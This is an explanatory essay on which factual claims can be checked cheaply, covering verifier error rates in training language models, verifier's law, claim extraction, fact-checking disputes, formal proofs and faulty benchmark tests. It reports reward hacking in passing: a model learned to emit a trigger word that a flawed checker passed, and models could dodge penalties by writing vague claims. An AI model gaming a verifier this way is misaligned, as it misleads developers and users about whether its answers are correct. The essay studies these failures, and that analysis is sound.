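# Which factual claims can be checked cheaply, and which cannot

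## What it means to check a claim, and what a check costs

Verifying a statement means finding out whether it is true. People do this when they add up a bill a second time, look up a date in an archive, or wait until Friday to see whether it rains. Since about 2024, developers have also regularly trained language models, the programs behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, partly on the results of automatic checks. This training can use a check a million times if a program can run it in a second, but not if it requires a ten-year study, and some statements cannot be checked at all. How truthful such training can make a model depends partly on which statements can be checked, and how quickly.

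A claim is a single statement that could be true or false and is small enough to judge alone. "Paris is the capital of France and has three million inhabitants" contains two claims. The first is true and the second is false (the city proper has a little over two million), so a single verdict on the sentence would hide the difference. A verifier is anything that returns a verdict on a claim, such as a program, a search through documents, a person, or a later event that settles it. Verification is cheap when its cost, delay and error rate are low enough to repeat the check many thousands of times.

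### Training on text and training on verdicts

Imitation training teaches a model to predict what people wrote, whether or not it was true. If three in ten people who write about a remedy repeat a false story about it, a model that imitates them perfectly will repeat the story about three times in ten. A model that always gives its most probable answer can do somewhat better than its average source, because it avoids errors that differ from writer to writer, but it will still repeat errors that most writers share.

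Outcome-based training rewards a model for answers that pass a verifier, whether or not a person would have written them. The model produces several answers to a question, the verifier checks each one, and training makes the answers that passed more likely. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, describes reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the version used to train most open reasoning models. In this version, a program extracts the model's final answer and compares it with a reference, or runs the model's code against tests.

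Training with a verifier could make a model more truthful than the human text it learned from. If the right answer turns up in one attempt out of fifty and the popular wrong answer in thirty, the verifier rewards only the right answer, which becomes more common as training repeats. This works only if the model sometimes produces the right answer and the verifier relies on something other than the belief it is checking. A verifier that looks answers up in the same mistaken articles will approve the same false ones.

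### The four prices

The obvious cost of checking is money. A ten-minute check by a qualified person paid $60 an hour costs $10, so a hundred thousand such checks cost a million dollars. Much of the spending can come before the first check. Jason Wei's *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law* (July 2025), an essay on his own site, notes that checking a proposed answer to a competition math problem is trivial with the answer key in hand. Test cases with ample coverage make a program similarly easy to check. But somebody has to write the key or the tests, and *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) points out that writing a specification means producing something from scratch, whereas applying one only requires judging. The difficulty that the checker was supposed to remove therefore returns when someone has to write the specification.

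Delay is the time between the claim and the verdict. Wei imagines a diet of only bison and broccoli, which takes a moment to propose but years to test on a general population. By the time the verdict arrives, the developer has probably retired the model that produced the claim.

A verifier's false-positive rate is the share of false claims it passes, and its false-negative rate is the share of true claims it rejects. These two kinds of error do different damage, and a single "accuracy" figure doesn't show which kind a verifier makes.

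Coverage is the share of claims on which the verifier can return any verdict. A pocket calculator is cheap, instant and almost never wrong, but it can't check nearly all of the things people say to each other. METR, which measures what AI systems can do, gives another example of limited coverage in its *Research Update* (2025). Automatic scoring doesn't cover the quality of a program's documentation, because nobody can easily write test cases for it. METR adds that if models do better on work that a program can score, scores on that work will overstate how useful the models are in practice.

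Improving fact-checking in one respect often makes it worse in another. A fact-checker who declines every doubtful case makes fewer errors but covers fewer claims. Getting a second opinion on each claim may also reduce errors, but it doubles the expense.

### What an imperfect verdict is worth

Let a verifier give a reward of 1 to each answer it passes and 0 to each answer it rejects. A true answer then earns, on average, 1 minus the false-negative rate. A false answer earns the false-positive rate. Subtracting one from the other gives the average advantage of being right:

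*reward gap = 1 − false-positive rate − false-negative rate*

Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025) derive this relation formally in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*. Gupta and Joshi find the same quantity across several strands of the literature under the name J.

A verifier with 5% false positives and 10% false negatives gives true answers an average score of 0.90 and false ones 0.05, a gap of 0.85. If 200 of 1,000 answers are true, it passes 180 of them and 40 of the 800 false ones, so about 82% of the answers it passes are true. If only 20 of the 1,000 are true, it passes 18 of them and 49 of the 980 false ones, so only about 27% of the answers it passes are true. The verifier's error rates are the same in both cases, but the second set contains more false answers for it to pass.

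The difference between 82% and 27% matters a great deal to a reader who relies on the passed answers, but it matters less in training. The usual training methods compare each answer with the average of a group of answers to the same question. With groups of eight and 2% of answers true, about 85% of groups contain no true answer, and in about a third of those the verifier passes at least one false answer. Each of these groups pushes the model towards a falsehood. If the errors are random, the pushes go in different directions and tend to cancel, while the rare true answers become slightly more likely each time they appear.

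*Rate or Fate?* (2026) derives how training depends on the gap between the share of true answers a verifier passes and the share of false ones it passes. The model learns when the gap is above zero, and noise mainly slows it down. It drifts when the gap is zero, as with a verifier that passes 60% of both true and false answers, because the verdicts carry no information. It gets worse when the gap is below zero. The paper's experiments with programming tasks reproduced the predicted boundary at zero. Gupta and Joshi review other experiments that match the predictions less well. Lv and colleagues reversed the verdicts on 40% of questions, which leaves a gap of only 0.2. Qwen2.5-7B still improved from about 5% to 72% on a mathematics test, compared with 76% with clean verdicts. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when they reversed 30%, although the formula predicts only slower learning at the resulting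 gap of 0.4.

The formula also assumes, as Cai and colleagues state, that the chance of an error depends only on whether the answer is true. Real verifiers violate this assumption. In a study by Egashira and colleagues, which Gupta and Joshi also describe, the checker for some arithmetic tasks wrongly passed answers that contained a trigger word. With "python" as the trigger, the share of problems that the model got right fell from 85.6% to 0.6%, because the model learned to produce the trigger instead of the sum. A trigger that worked only half the time did no such harm. So a verifier with few errors can be worse to train on than one with many, if the model can learn to trigger those few errors repeatedly. The same could happen with factual claims if, for example, a checker were more lenient toward any sentence with an official-looking citation.

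### Verifier's law

Wei proposed a general rule that he called verifier's law: the ease of training AI to do a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is, and AI will eventually solve every task that is both solvable and easy to verify. He lists five conditions for an easy check: everyone agrees on what a good solution is, a check takes seconds, many checks can run at once, the verdict closely tracks the solution's real quality, and the check can rank solutions by how good they are.

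Speed, scale and low noise correspond to delay, money and error. These matter only once people agree on what counts as good, because a check needs a standard. The requirement that answers can be ranked suits a bridge design better than a single claim, which is either true or false, but Wei notes that averaging pass-or-fail verdicts over many examples still gives a graded score. His list omits coverage because he takes tasks one at a time, but coverage may well be the biggest difficulty in checking whether a whole assistant is truthful.

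His main evidence is that most AI benchmarks have been easy to verify and that models have gone on to solve them. He also grants that a benchmark without the first four properties would struggle to become popular. This weakens the evidence, because it leaves few hard-to-verify benchmarks on which the law could have failed. More recent support comes from Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (April 2026), in which Ryan Greenblatt forecast that by the end of the year AI systems would succeed half the time on software engineering tasks that take people years, provided the result is easy to check and the task needs few new ideas. But such tasks also tend to be easy to split up and hand out in pieces, which could explain some of the performance. "Proportional" is best read loosely, because nobody has measured verifiability on a scale that would give the word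 its mathematical sense.

### Is checking easier than producing?

The law rests on an old intuition that an answer is easier to check than to find. A sudoku takes perhaps an hour to solve but a minute to check. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) attributes this difference to the time spent searching, since anyone who has a verifier can also produce answers by proposing candidates and testing each in turn. P versus NP, a famous open problem in computer science, is the question of whether some cleverer method can always avoid the search. Most computer scientists expect that the answer is no.

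On LessWrong, a forum where researchers discuss AI safety, John Wentworth objected that the intuition that checking is easier than producing rests on a biased sample. NP is, roughly, the class of problems whose solutions are easy to check, so a comparison within NP covers only problems selected for easy checking. His counterexample was a program that halts. It is easy to write a program that prints one word and stops, but no procedure can correctly determine, for every program, whether it will ever stop.

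Paul Christiano, another researcher in the field, replied that people get the intuition from work, not from complexity theory. Reviewing a paper is easier than writing it, and investigators often catch a fraud with a small fraction of the effort that went into committing it. In his view, the halting example shows only that borderline cases are hard. A customer who orders a pile of sand more than six inches high and receives one barely taller than that would need precise instruments to check it, but can ask for a taller pile instead. A programmer can likewise send back code that is too tangled to judge.

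Wentworth answered that sending things back gives little protection against an opponent who looks for exactly the cases that will fool you. Reviewing feels easy, he said, because nobody expects a reviewer to catch every error. Christiano agreed that catching everything is very hard and denied that delegation requires it. A fair chance of detection will often do, and once somebody points to a flaw in a piece of software, confirming the flaw is usually quick. (Confirming one flaw does not show that there are no others, though, and "this code has no security holes" is often the claim that the buyer cares about.)

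In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (2024), Wentworth extended the argument to household goods. He expects that most of the things he owns are worse than they need be, in ways he would have paid to avoid but has never noticed because he did not know what to look for. This is an argument against the view that checking is easy, but not against the view that checking is easier than producing, since finding the faults in a refrigerator could still take less work than designing a better one. For training, the absolute amount of work matters rather than the comparison, so a check that takes a month is not useful just because producing the answer took a year.

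It is hard to compare the effort of producing a factual claim with the effort of checking it, because "producing" can mean stating the claim or finding out that it is true. Stating a claim takes almost no effort, and Wei observes that checking every statement in an essay might take longer than writing the essay. Finding out whether a claim is true often takes the same work as checking it. Someone who wants to know whether the bison diet works needs the same trial as someone who doubts that it does. Checking takes less work than finding out when a claim comes with evidence, such as a proof, a calculation or a page reference. Christiano's advice to send things back can then be applied by rejecting claims that come without evidence, though this would also reject many true claims.

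Findings are mixed on whether language models check facts better than they produce them. *The Future of Facts* (2026) cites an earlier evaluation of the model Qwen-2 that found no such advantage on Natural Questions, a standard set of factual questions. The paper attributes this result to the training text's heavy coverage of those facts and maintains that the advantage exists elsewhere. *Can we safely automate alignment research*, an essay on delegating safety research to AI, ranks tasks by how easy they are to evaluate. Tasks that aim to raise a number are the easiest, ordinary science is harder, and conceptual research is harder still.

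### What stands in the way of a check

A LessWrong post, *9 kinds of hard to verify tasks*, compares dividing tasks into easy and hard to verify with dividing birds into ravens and non-ravens. Dividing claims this way is also too coarse, because a claim can be hard to check for several quite different reasons.

| Barrier | Example of a claim | Could better tools lower it? |
|---|---|---|
| Too costly now | Every statement in this 400-page biography is accurate | Yes. The evidence exists and the labour is the obstacle |
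| Too late | This bridge will stand for a hundred years | Hardly. A simulation gives an early estimate, but the verdict has to wait |
| Evidence private | My neighbour earns less than I do | In part. Someone has to give permission first |
| Cause not identifiable | The new manager brought about the rise in sales | For future cases, if someone plans an experiment in advance |
| Evidence destroyed | The letter that burned in 1850 contained a confession | Only if another trace survives |
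| No agreed fact | This poem is better than that one | No |

Cost is the barrier to checking that is most likely to fall, because language models make checks cheaper, though they also make errors of their own. Cunningham (2025), in *LLM verification*, predicts that documents will come with a checklist of properties that language models have verified, including the accuracy of factual claims, much as programmers already attach tests to code. His sample checklist has one column each for Claude, Gemini and GPT. Three ticks would be weaker evidence than they appear, because models tend to make the same mistakes. Gupta and Joshi report a study in which nine leading model judges together provided about as much information as two independent votes.

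When evidence is private, the checker usually lacks consent to see it. Claims about causes are harder to check. In the discussion under his essay, Wentworth describes a project in which a hundred workers must each do their part correctly, and the product fails. A worker who built one component cannot tell, even afterwards, whether he did his job, and finding the fault would be a large project in itself. When people disagree about what makes one poem better than another, a panel can vote, but the vote checks a different claim, that the panel preferred this poem. A single claim can also face several barriers. "The diet added five years to her life" can only be checked late, depends on private evidence and asserts a cause. Access to her medical records would remove only the second barrier.

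In *Language, Truth and Logic* (1936), A. J. Ayer drew a related distinction between claims that people can verify in practice and claims that they can verify only in principle. His example of the second kind was that there are mountains on the far side of the moon. Nobody could go and look at the time, but people knew what looking would involve, and in 1959 a Soviet probe photographed the far side. Michael Dummett later asked whether a claim that nobody could settle even in principle is true or false. One of his examples was "Jones was brave", said of a man who died without ever having faced danger.

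Majumdar (2026), in *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, gives a mathematical version of a similar split. He defines a task's reliability ceiling as the share of the uncertainty about the correct output that the input removes. If the uncertainty is 10 bits and the user's question removes 6, the ceiling is 0.6. Suppose 3 of the remaining 4 bits depend on context that someone could supply, such as a document or a test result, and 1 depends on context with no fixed value, such as a reader's taste. Better search and tools could then raise the ceiling to 0.9 at most. A task is "fully verifiable" if the input removes all the uncertainty (arithmetic, formal proofs), "ideally verifiable" if extra context could remove the rest (factual questions, medical diagnosis), and "unverifiable" if any of it depends on context with no fixed value (creative writing, open-ended advice).

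When a check costs too much or the evidence is private, someone could still supply the missing context. When there is no agreed fact, the missing context has no fixed value. The burned letter doesn't fit neatly into either group, because it said something definite but nobody can supply it. The ceiling also measures how far the input determines the target answer, which is different from whether that answer is true. If every target answer repeated the same popular mistake, the ceiling would still be a perfect 1.

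Majumdar classifies tasks, which are much larger units than claims. He counts open-ended advice as unverifiable, but an answer to someone who asks whether to move abroad may include a visa fee, which the government publishes, along with a forecast of rents and an opinion about which city is more pleasant to live in.

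## Splitting an answer into claims and asking what would settle each

Suppose a borrower in Britain who owes £200,000 asks an assistant whether to fix their mortgage rate, which means agreeing with the lender on an interest rate that will not change for a set period. The assistant replies with a monthly payment, some remarks about the Bank of England, a forecast and a recommendation. The reply has to be split into claims before anyone can judge how hard it is to check, because a calculator would settle the monthly payment but nothing would settle at least one of the other claims.

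The checker extracts the claims, rewrites each so that it makes sense on its own, and drops whatever is not a claim. For each remaining claim, the checker asks what observation would settle it, who could make that observation, when they could make it, and what resources it would take.

### From an answer to a list of claims

*Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (Metropolitansky and Larson, 2025) describes Claimify, a Microsoft Research tool that splits an answer into sentences and uses a language model to extract claims from each one in three stages. First, the model deletes any parts of the sentence that can't be verified. It then looks for ambiguity, such as "they" and "next year" in "They will update the policy next year". If readers would agree on the meaning given the question and the surrounding text, the model writes that meaning in. Otherwise, it discards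 the sentence. Finally, it breaks the sentence into claims and puts brackets around anything it inferred, so that a checker can see what the answer did not state outright.

An assistant might tell the borrower, "At that rate you would pay £1,169 a month." A checker who sees only this sentence can't check it. The self-contained version is "The monthly payment on a £200,000 repayment mortgage at 5% over 25 years is £1,169." The word "repayment" matters, because the monthly payment on an interest-only mortgage would be £833.

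Deciding how much context a claim needs is harder. Poynter's *How to Fact-Check Politics and the Media*, a primer from a journalism institute, advises making the statement as short as possible without losing any context. Metropolitansky and Larson test for missing context by writing the fullest version of the claim they can, looking for evidence on the short and full versions separately, and comparing the verdicts. Missing context is a problem only if adding it would change the verdict. For example, "The court helped secure Bush's presidency through its split decision to halt the Florida ..." does not name the court, but adding the name would not change the verdict because only one court fits.

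It is also unclear when to stop splitting. "California and New York implemented a plastic bag ban" contains two claims, but one could also extract "California exists". Metropolitansky and Larson point out this problem and cite earlier work in which finer splitting did not consistently improve fact-checking. A sensible place to stop is where further splitting would no longer produce parts that could receive different verdicts or need different checks. Splitting further can also distort a score. An answer with one true claim and one false one is 50% correct, but if the extractor adds eight trivial truths, it becomes 90% correct.

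Fact-checkers differ on which sentences to drop, beyond obvious cases such as questions, orders and greetings. Chequeado's *Public discourse fact-checking method* (2021), from an Argentine fact-checking organisation, also excludes promises, comments and opinions. Nieminen and Sankari (2021), in *Checking PolitiFact’s Fact-Checks*, list fifteen kinds of sentence they consider uncheckable, including claims about the future and about personal experience. Their list suits a journalist who has to publish a verdict this week. It is too strict for someone who wants to know how much of an answer could ever be checked, because forecasts can be checked later and evidence about personal experience often exists in private hands. "I can't save for a deposit" is a standard example of an uncheckable personal claim, yet the speaker's bank statements would largely settle it. Value judgments are also worth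 keeping, marked as having no agreed fact, because deleting them would hide how much of the advice depends on them.

### What would settle it?

Before looking for evidence, it helps to name the observation that would make a claim false. No observation would clearly refute "Rates will fall." It could mean Bank Rate, the interest rate that the Bank of England sets, or the rates that lenders charge on new mortgages, and the two can move in opposite directions. It also gives no date, so a forecaster who has been wrong for three years can still say that the fall is coming. "Bank Rate will be below 4% on 1 December 2027" can be settled with a yes or no, because anyone can look up the rate for free on that day.

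Making the claim precise also changes it, however. If Bank Rate started at 3.5% and rose to 3.75%, the precise forecast would come true even though rates had gone up. The borrower wanted to know what would happen to the mortgage payment, and may not care whether Bank Rate is above or below 4%. Anyone who rewrites a claim to make it checkable should ask whether the original speaker would accept the new version.

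A single word can have several meanings that need different checks. Suppose the assistant writes that the Bank's last statement "signals" lower rates. If this means the Bank will cut rates, the claim is a forecast. If it means investors took the statement that way, market prices on the day are good evidence. If it means the committee intended to send this message, the evidence is in the members' own thoughts and perhaps in private notes. Unless someone picks one of these meanings, a checker can only ask experienced readers for their interpretation, and they may well disagree.

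Here is the whole mortgage answer as seven claims. The energy shock in the fourth claim is the jump in gas prices after Russia invaded Ukraine.

| Claim | Verifier | Delay | Barrier |
|---|---|---|---|
| The monthly payment on a £200,000 repayment mortgage at 5% over 25 years is £1,169 | A short program | None | None |
| Bank Rate today is the figure that the answer gives | The Bank of England's website | None | None, but the verdict expires when the rate changes |
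| Bank Rate will be lower in twelve months than it is today | The same website, a year from now | Twelve months | Too late |
| Without the 2022 energy shock, Bank Rate would have stayed below 4% | Economic models, which can disagree | Waiting does not help | Cause not identifiable |
| The Bank's last statement signals lower rates | Experienced readers of such statements | Hours | No agreed fact about what the words imply |
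| Fixing will leave this borrower better off over 25 years | The borrower's payments, compared with an estimate of what they would have been without fixing | Up to 25 years | Too late, evidence private, cause hard to identify |
| A predictable payment is worth its extra cost | None, though the borrower can state a preference | Waiting does not help | No agreed fact |

Checking the payment and today's Bank Rate costs almost nothing. Asking several economists to interpret the Bank's statement might cost a few hundred pounds and would produce a count of opinions. The 25-year claim cannot be settled this year, however much anyone spends.

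The borrower asked whether to fix the rate, and the two claims that anyone can check today barely affect that decision. The recommendation depends mostly on the forecast, the 25-year comparison and the value of a predictable payment. If a developer scored the assistant only on the claims that can be checked now, the assistant could get full marks for bad advice.

### How well people and models sort claims

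Most people can tell checkable statements from uncheckable ones, though not reliably. Merpert, Furman and colleagues (2017), in *Is That Even Checkable?*, gave 3,357 people an extract from a fictional political speech and asked which of its eight statements contained checkable facts. On average they classified 69% correctly, where guessing would have given 50%. Participants who worked with data did better, and in a randomised experiment, a short training session raised scores significantly. Political affiliation slightly reduced people's ability to judge statements by named politicians. The test used only eight statements from one speech, so the average could easily have been different for another text.

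Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, found that the definition of a claim its volunteers had been using, "an assertion about the world that can be checked", left too much open. *Towards Automated Factchecking* (Konstantinovskiy, Price and colleagues, 2018) replaced it with seven categories: personal experience, quantities in the past or present, correlation or causation, current laws or rules, predictions, other claims, and sentences that are not claims. Eighty volunteers then used these to sort 6,304 sentences from the subtitles of British political television.

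The researchers measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 0 when people agree no more often than by chance and 1 when they always agree. Across the seven categories it was 0.46. Merging the categories into "claim" and "not a claim" raised it to 0.53. It reached 0.70 when the researchers counted only quantities as claims and left out predictions and personal experience. People disagreed over "other claim" and "not a claim" more than five times as often as over any other pair of categories. So people largely agree that a sentence with a statistic in it is a claim, but they disagree about which other sentences count as claims.

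Full Fact's categories describe what a claim is about, not what would settle it. The mortgage payment and today's Bank Rate are both quantities, but checking one takes a calculation and checking the other takes a record. Bank Rate in a year and the borrower's position in 25 years are both predictions, but they may be settled 24 years apart. The categories help with extracting claims, but a checker still has to ask who could observe the answer, when, and how much work that would take.

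Konstantinovskiy and colleagues also trained software on the volunteers' labels. About 88% of the sentences it flagged were claims, and it found 80% of all the claims. It was much worse at telling kinds of claims apart. On a scale where 1 is perfect, it scored 0.79 for quantities, 0.37 for predictions, 0.21 for causal claims and 0.07 for laws and rules. The software had few examples of the rarer kinds to learn from, and today's language models are far more capable. Still, it is easy to see why causal claims were harder to identify than quantities. A number is visible in the sentence, while "crime fell after the reform" may or may not be a claim about causes.

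More recent work suggests that practice helps people agree. Metropolitansky and Larson had three people who knew the field label whether each of 6,490 sentences from Microsoft Copilot's answers contained a factual claim. Their agreement (alpha) was 0.44 in the first practice round. After two rounds of discussing their disagreements, it was 0.72 on the remaining sentences, and 0.86 for labels they marked as high-confidence. Much of the early disagreement was therefore probably about the instructions. In a smaller test, GPT-4o judged whether extracted claims followed from their source sentences and disagreed with the researchers on 5 of 80.

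That last test cannot show whether an extractor has missed any claims. *WILDCLAIMS* (Joko, Amirshahi and colleagues, 2025) ran two extraction methods on the same 3,000 conversations and got 31,108 claims from one and 90,797 from the other. A figure such as "x% of the claims in this answer are true" therefore depends heavily on which method extracted the claims.

### Where splitting goes wrong

The most common danger is losing a qualifier. Metropolitansky and Larson imagine a podcast about electric vehicles on which John Smith supports government regulations. If an extractor writes only "John Smith supports government regulations", a checker may find that Smith opposes regulation of healthcare and mark the claim false, although the original sentence was true. In another of their examples, an extractor shortens "Miller has been described as the architect of Trump's controversial immigration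 policies" to "Miller has been described as an architect". A search might then find a John Miller who designs buildings, and the checker would accept the claim based on evidence about the wrong man.

Attributions are easy to lose in the same way. Full Fact's volunteers classed this sentence as a prediction: "The IFS says that school funding will have fallen by 5% by 2019." It contains a claim about what the Institute for Fiscal Studies, a London research institute, said, which a search can settle at once, and a claim about school funding, which nobody could settle until 2019. If the extractor keeps only the funding claim, the checker has to wait for a verdict on something the speaker may not have endorsed. If it keeps only the claim about what the institute said, a correctly attributed but mistaken forecast passes as true.

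Splitting can also go wrong when every claim on the list is accurate. Suppose the assistant tells the borrower that a variable-rate mortgage at 4.5% would cost £1,112 a month, that the fixed one at 5% would cost £1,169, and that the fixed one also carries a fee. All three claims could be true, and together they suggest that the variable mortgage is cheaper. But the assistant hasn't mentioned that the variable rate can change, and at 6% the payment would be £1,289. Checking each claim separately won't catch this, because the assistant implied the misleading claim without stating it. The remedy is to add the implied claim, "the variable mortgage will cost less over the next five years", to the list and ask what would settle it, which in this case depends on a forecast of interest rates.

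Nieminen and Sankari propose something similar for checking a politician's claim that compares the average salaries of politicians and teachers. The comparison may be unfair even if both figures are right. They would have the checker rate the "comparison of politicians' and teachers' average salaries", so that readers do not think "half true" refers to the figures.

Vague claims cause the opposite trouble, because they never receive a verdict. Nieminen and Sankari found that PolitiFact, a large American fact-checker, had ruled on claims that ratings were "way down" and that a party had taken a "shellacking" in an election, so it had to invent the threshold. But some vague claims are false on any reading. When Donald Trump said that crime in Germany was "way up", PolitiFact only needed to check whether crime had risen, and it had not.

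Claimify discards a sentence if it cannot resolve an ambiguity, even when other parts of the sentence are clear. This is reasonable for a fact-checker, who would rather skip a claim than check the wrong one. But if a developer trained a model by penalising false claims and ignoring discarded sentences, the model could learn to avoid the penalty by writing something vague, such as "rates may ease in due course", whenever it was unsure. To prevent this, the developer would also have to count the discarded sentences and give a low score to answers with many of them.

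### The dispute over political statements

Some critics doubt that anyone can split political statements neutrally. Uscinski and Butler (2013), in *The Epistemology of Fact Checking*, accuse fact-checkers of treating a statement that contains several facts as a single fact, and of rating predictions before the events happen. They argue that both habits assume facts are unambiguous and leave no room for real political debate, so that a politician who disagrees with the checker must be lying.

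PolitiFact sometimes bundles several claims under one rating, and it sometimes rates predictions. In a random sample of its work from 2007 to 2019, Nieminen and Sankari found that 33% of fact-checks gave one rating to a statement with several claims, and that 11% rated something they considered uncheckable. For example, PolitiFact gave a single "Mostly True" to Senator Amy Klobuchar's remark that millions of Americans need mental healthcare, that Iowa has only 64 public beds for it, and that other states are similar. By the figures PolitiFact consulted, the first claim was true, but Iowa had 2 beds per 100,000 people while the country as a whole had 11.7, which counts against the claim that other states are similar.

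Nieminen and Sankari recommend more careful splitting to address these faults. They also set out a more serious objection, which concerns context. Uscinski and Butler accept that a checker must sometimes join claims together to judge them fairly. But the context that matters to them is the state of the world that a claim describes, and people can legitimately disagree about which parts of it are relevant. If a minister says that unemployment fell by 100,000, one checker may think it essential that unemployment was already falling under the previous government, and another may think this irrelevant. On this view, no rule of language can decide how to split the statement, because the decision is political.

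Amazeen (2015), in *Revisiting the Epistemology of Fact-Checking*, replied that Uscinski and Butler had drawn some of their examples from organisations that do not check facts regularly or consistently, and had not counted how often the faults occur. She also presented a study in which fact-checkers were highly consistent. Uscinski (2015), in *The Epistemology of Fact Checking (Is Still Naìve)*, answered that agreement does not prove accuracy, since fact-checkers who share a political bias would also agree. He added that she had not distinguished verifiable facts from predictions and disputed causes.

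Uscinski is right that agreement alone proves little. Disagreement is more informative, because two conflicting verdicts on the same claim cannot both be correct, but studies differ on how often fact-checkers disagree. The political scientist Chloe Lim, whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *Checking how fact-checkers check?* (2017), found that two fact-checkers rarely checked the same statement. When they did, their agreement was 0.52 on Cohen's kappa, a scale similar to alpha, which she considers too low for social science. Nieminen and Sankari report that in her study the two agreed well on obvious truths and falsehoods and less well on ambiguous statements. *“Fact-checking” fact checkers* (2023) compared PolitiFact with the website Snopes and found only one conflicting verdict among 749 matching claims after some adjustment. Part of the difference may come from how strictly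 each study defined a conflict.

The context test only partly answers Uscinski and Butler's objection, because somebody has to write the fullest version of the claim. Metropolitansky and Larson, who propose the test, concede that there is rarely one correct way to do this. They suggest repeating the test with several versions; if the verdict stays the same, the choice of context did not matter. The verdict on the mortgage payment would probably stay the same, because lenders' conventions leave little room for dispute once the loan, the rate and the term are known. The verdict on the energy shock could easily change, depending on whether the fuller version also removes the supply problems left by the pandemic or the government's help with energy bills.

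## Mathematics and code: claims a program can check

The assistant told the borrower that a £200,000 repayment mortgage at 5% over 25 years costs £1,169 a month. The standard formula for the payment is

*payment = L × r ÷ (1 − (1 + r)^−n)*

where L is the loan, r is the monthly interest rate and n is the number of monthly payments. Here r is 0.05 ÷ 12 and n is 300, which gives £1,169.18, so the claim is true to the nearest pound. A laptop does this sum in far less than a thousandth of a second, and could check a million such claims for almost nothing.

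The formula applies only if the lender adds interest every month. If the lender adds it once a year, as many British lenders used to, the payment is £1,183. A program can do either calculation correctly, but only the mortgage contract shows which one the borrower needs. Claims in mathematics and code are the easiest to check, and much of the remaining difficulty is making sure the program checks what somebody wanted to know.

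### What a pass establishes

A proof checker reads a proof written in a formal language, such as the widely used Lean, and checks that every step follows from the axioms, the definitions or earlier steps. An author who can't yet prove a step in Lean can type "sorry" in its place, and Lean reports the gap. In August 2026, OpenAI published ten mathematical results from an early version of its Astra model, and according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI’s Astra solves 10 long-open math problems and publishes the proofs* (2026), the formal proofs contained no "sorry". When a proof passes, the formal statement follows from the axioms, but a rejection doesn't show that the statement is false, because people can write bad proofs of true statements.

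Running a proof checker takes little effort. Writing the formal proof takes more, because mathematicians normally skip steps that Lean requires, but language models now do much of this work. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems* reports that an OpenAI model took about 88 hours to develop its solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about fluid motion, and that formalising and verifying the solution took another 17 hours.

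Comparing a final answer with a reference answer, or key, is simpler. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026) explains that on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, the model submits its answer as a short Python function that must run within 30 seconds. A pass means that the answer matches the key, so it is only as reliable as the key.

A test suite runs software on chosen inputs and compares the results with what the tester expected. If the tests pass, they establish that the software behaved as expected on those inputs.

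### Proving the wrong statement

A formal statement can be true and still have a different meaning from the one its author intended. In Lean, subtraction on the natural numbers stops at zero, so 3 − 5 equals 0, and dividing by zero also gives 0. These conventions are convenient, but someone who forgets them can write a statement that looks like the intended theorem and means something else.

Contradictory assumptions are worse, because Lean will accept a proof of any conclusion from them. For example, "Every even prime number greater than two is a perfect square" is provable because no even prime is greater than two. The mistake is easy to see in that sentence, but harder to see when a statement has a dozen technical assumptions and two of them contradict each other.

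No program can fully check that a formal statement means what was intended, because the intended meaning is in somebody's head or in ordinary prose. A person has to read the statement and the definitions behind it, which is usually far less work than reading a proof that may be hundreds of times longer. Scientific American wrote that Lean's certificate for the Navier–Stokes proof "all but guarantees its correctness". That is fair for the formal statement, but mathematicians must still confirm that the statement describes the equations and conditions in the original problem.

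### Inputs that nobody tested

Suppose a programmer writes a calculator using the mortgage formula and tests it with interest rates from 1% to 15%. It passes every test but crashes when somebody enters an interest-free loan, because at a rate of zero the formula divides zero by zero.

Testing every input would prevent such surprises, but there are usually too many. A program that adds two 64-bit whole numbers, the ordinary size on a modern computer, has about 3 × 10^38 possible pairs to test. Trying them all at a billion tests a second would take about 10^22 years.

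Reading code instead of running it has a limit too, because no checker can determine for every program whether it ever stops. If such a checker existed, somebody could write a program that runs the checker on its own code and does the opposite of what the checker predicts, so the checker would be wrong about that program. Nor can a checker always determine whether a program is correct. For any program, somebody could write a second one that runs the first and then calculates mortgage payments correctly. The second program gives correct payments only if the first stops, so a procedure that could always recognise a correct mortgage calculator could also determine whether any program stops, which is impossible.

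This rules out a procedure that works for every program, but a programmer can still prove that one particular calculator is correct for every rate and term, and a proof checker can confirm that proof. To do this, the programmer has to state formally what "correct" means, including for an interest-free loan.

### Faults in the tests and the answer keys

Recent audits suggest that writing good tests is harder than it looks. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 programming tasks from real software projects. A model is given a description of a problem and changes the code, and hidden tests check whether the change works. Three experts had reviewed each task before OpenAI released the set in 2024.

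OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that the company's o3 model did not consistently solve in 64 attempts. At least six engineers examined each task, and they found serious faults in the tests or the description in 59.4% of them. In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests accepted only one way of writing the solution. One set of tests imported a function called "get_annotation", a name the task never mentioned, so a correct fix that used any other name failed. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for things the description didn't mention. For example, one description covered a single bug while the tests covered three.

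OpenAI picked tasks that the model tended to fail, so the 59.4% figure doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. But it amounts to 82 tasks, so at least 16% of the 500 were faulty, even after expert review.

OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-bench Pro but withdrew that advice in July 2026. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the 731 public tasks are broken. AI agents, with a researcher making the final judgment, found 200 broken tasks, and a separate review by engineers found 249. A LessWrong post, *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, reports that an independent audit of the full set found 15–24% of tasks unsolvable. OpenAI's count is probably higher partly because it includes tasks whose tests are too lenient. The engineers identified this as the main fault in 9.4% of all tasks, and the agents in 4.1%.

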